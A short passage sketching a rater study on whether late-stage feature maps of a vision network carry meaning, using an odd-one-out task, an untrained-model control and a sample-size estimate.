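One way to test whether late maps show meaning would be to give raters three maps without the photographs, two of them made from images of the same kind of object, and ask them to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right one time in three. Raters could also find the answer by matching similar shapes and poses, so the test should also be run with maps from an untrained model.

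With 400 independent answers for each combination of stage and network type, a true difference of 10 percentage points would be statistically significant about 80% of the time. Four stages and two types of network would need 3,200 answers, or 80 raters with 40 photographs each. Answers from the same rater or about the same photograph are not fully independent, so a real study would need more answers. It should also include specialists, because they usually write the captions.
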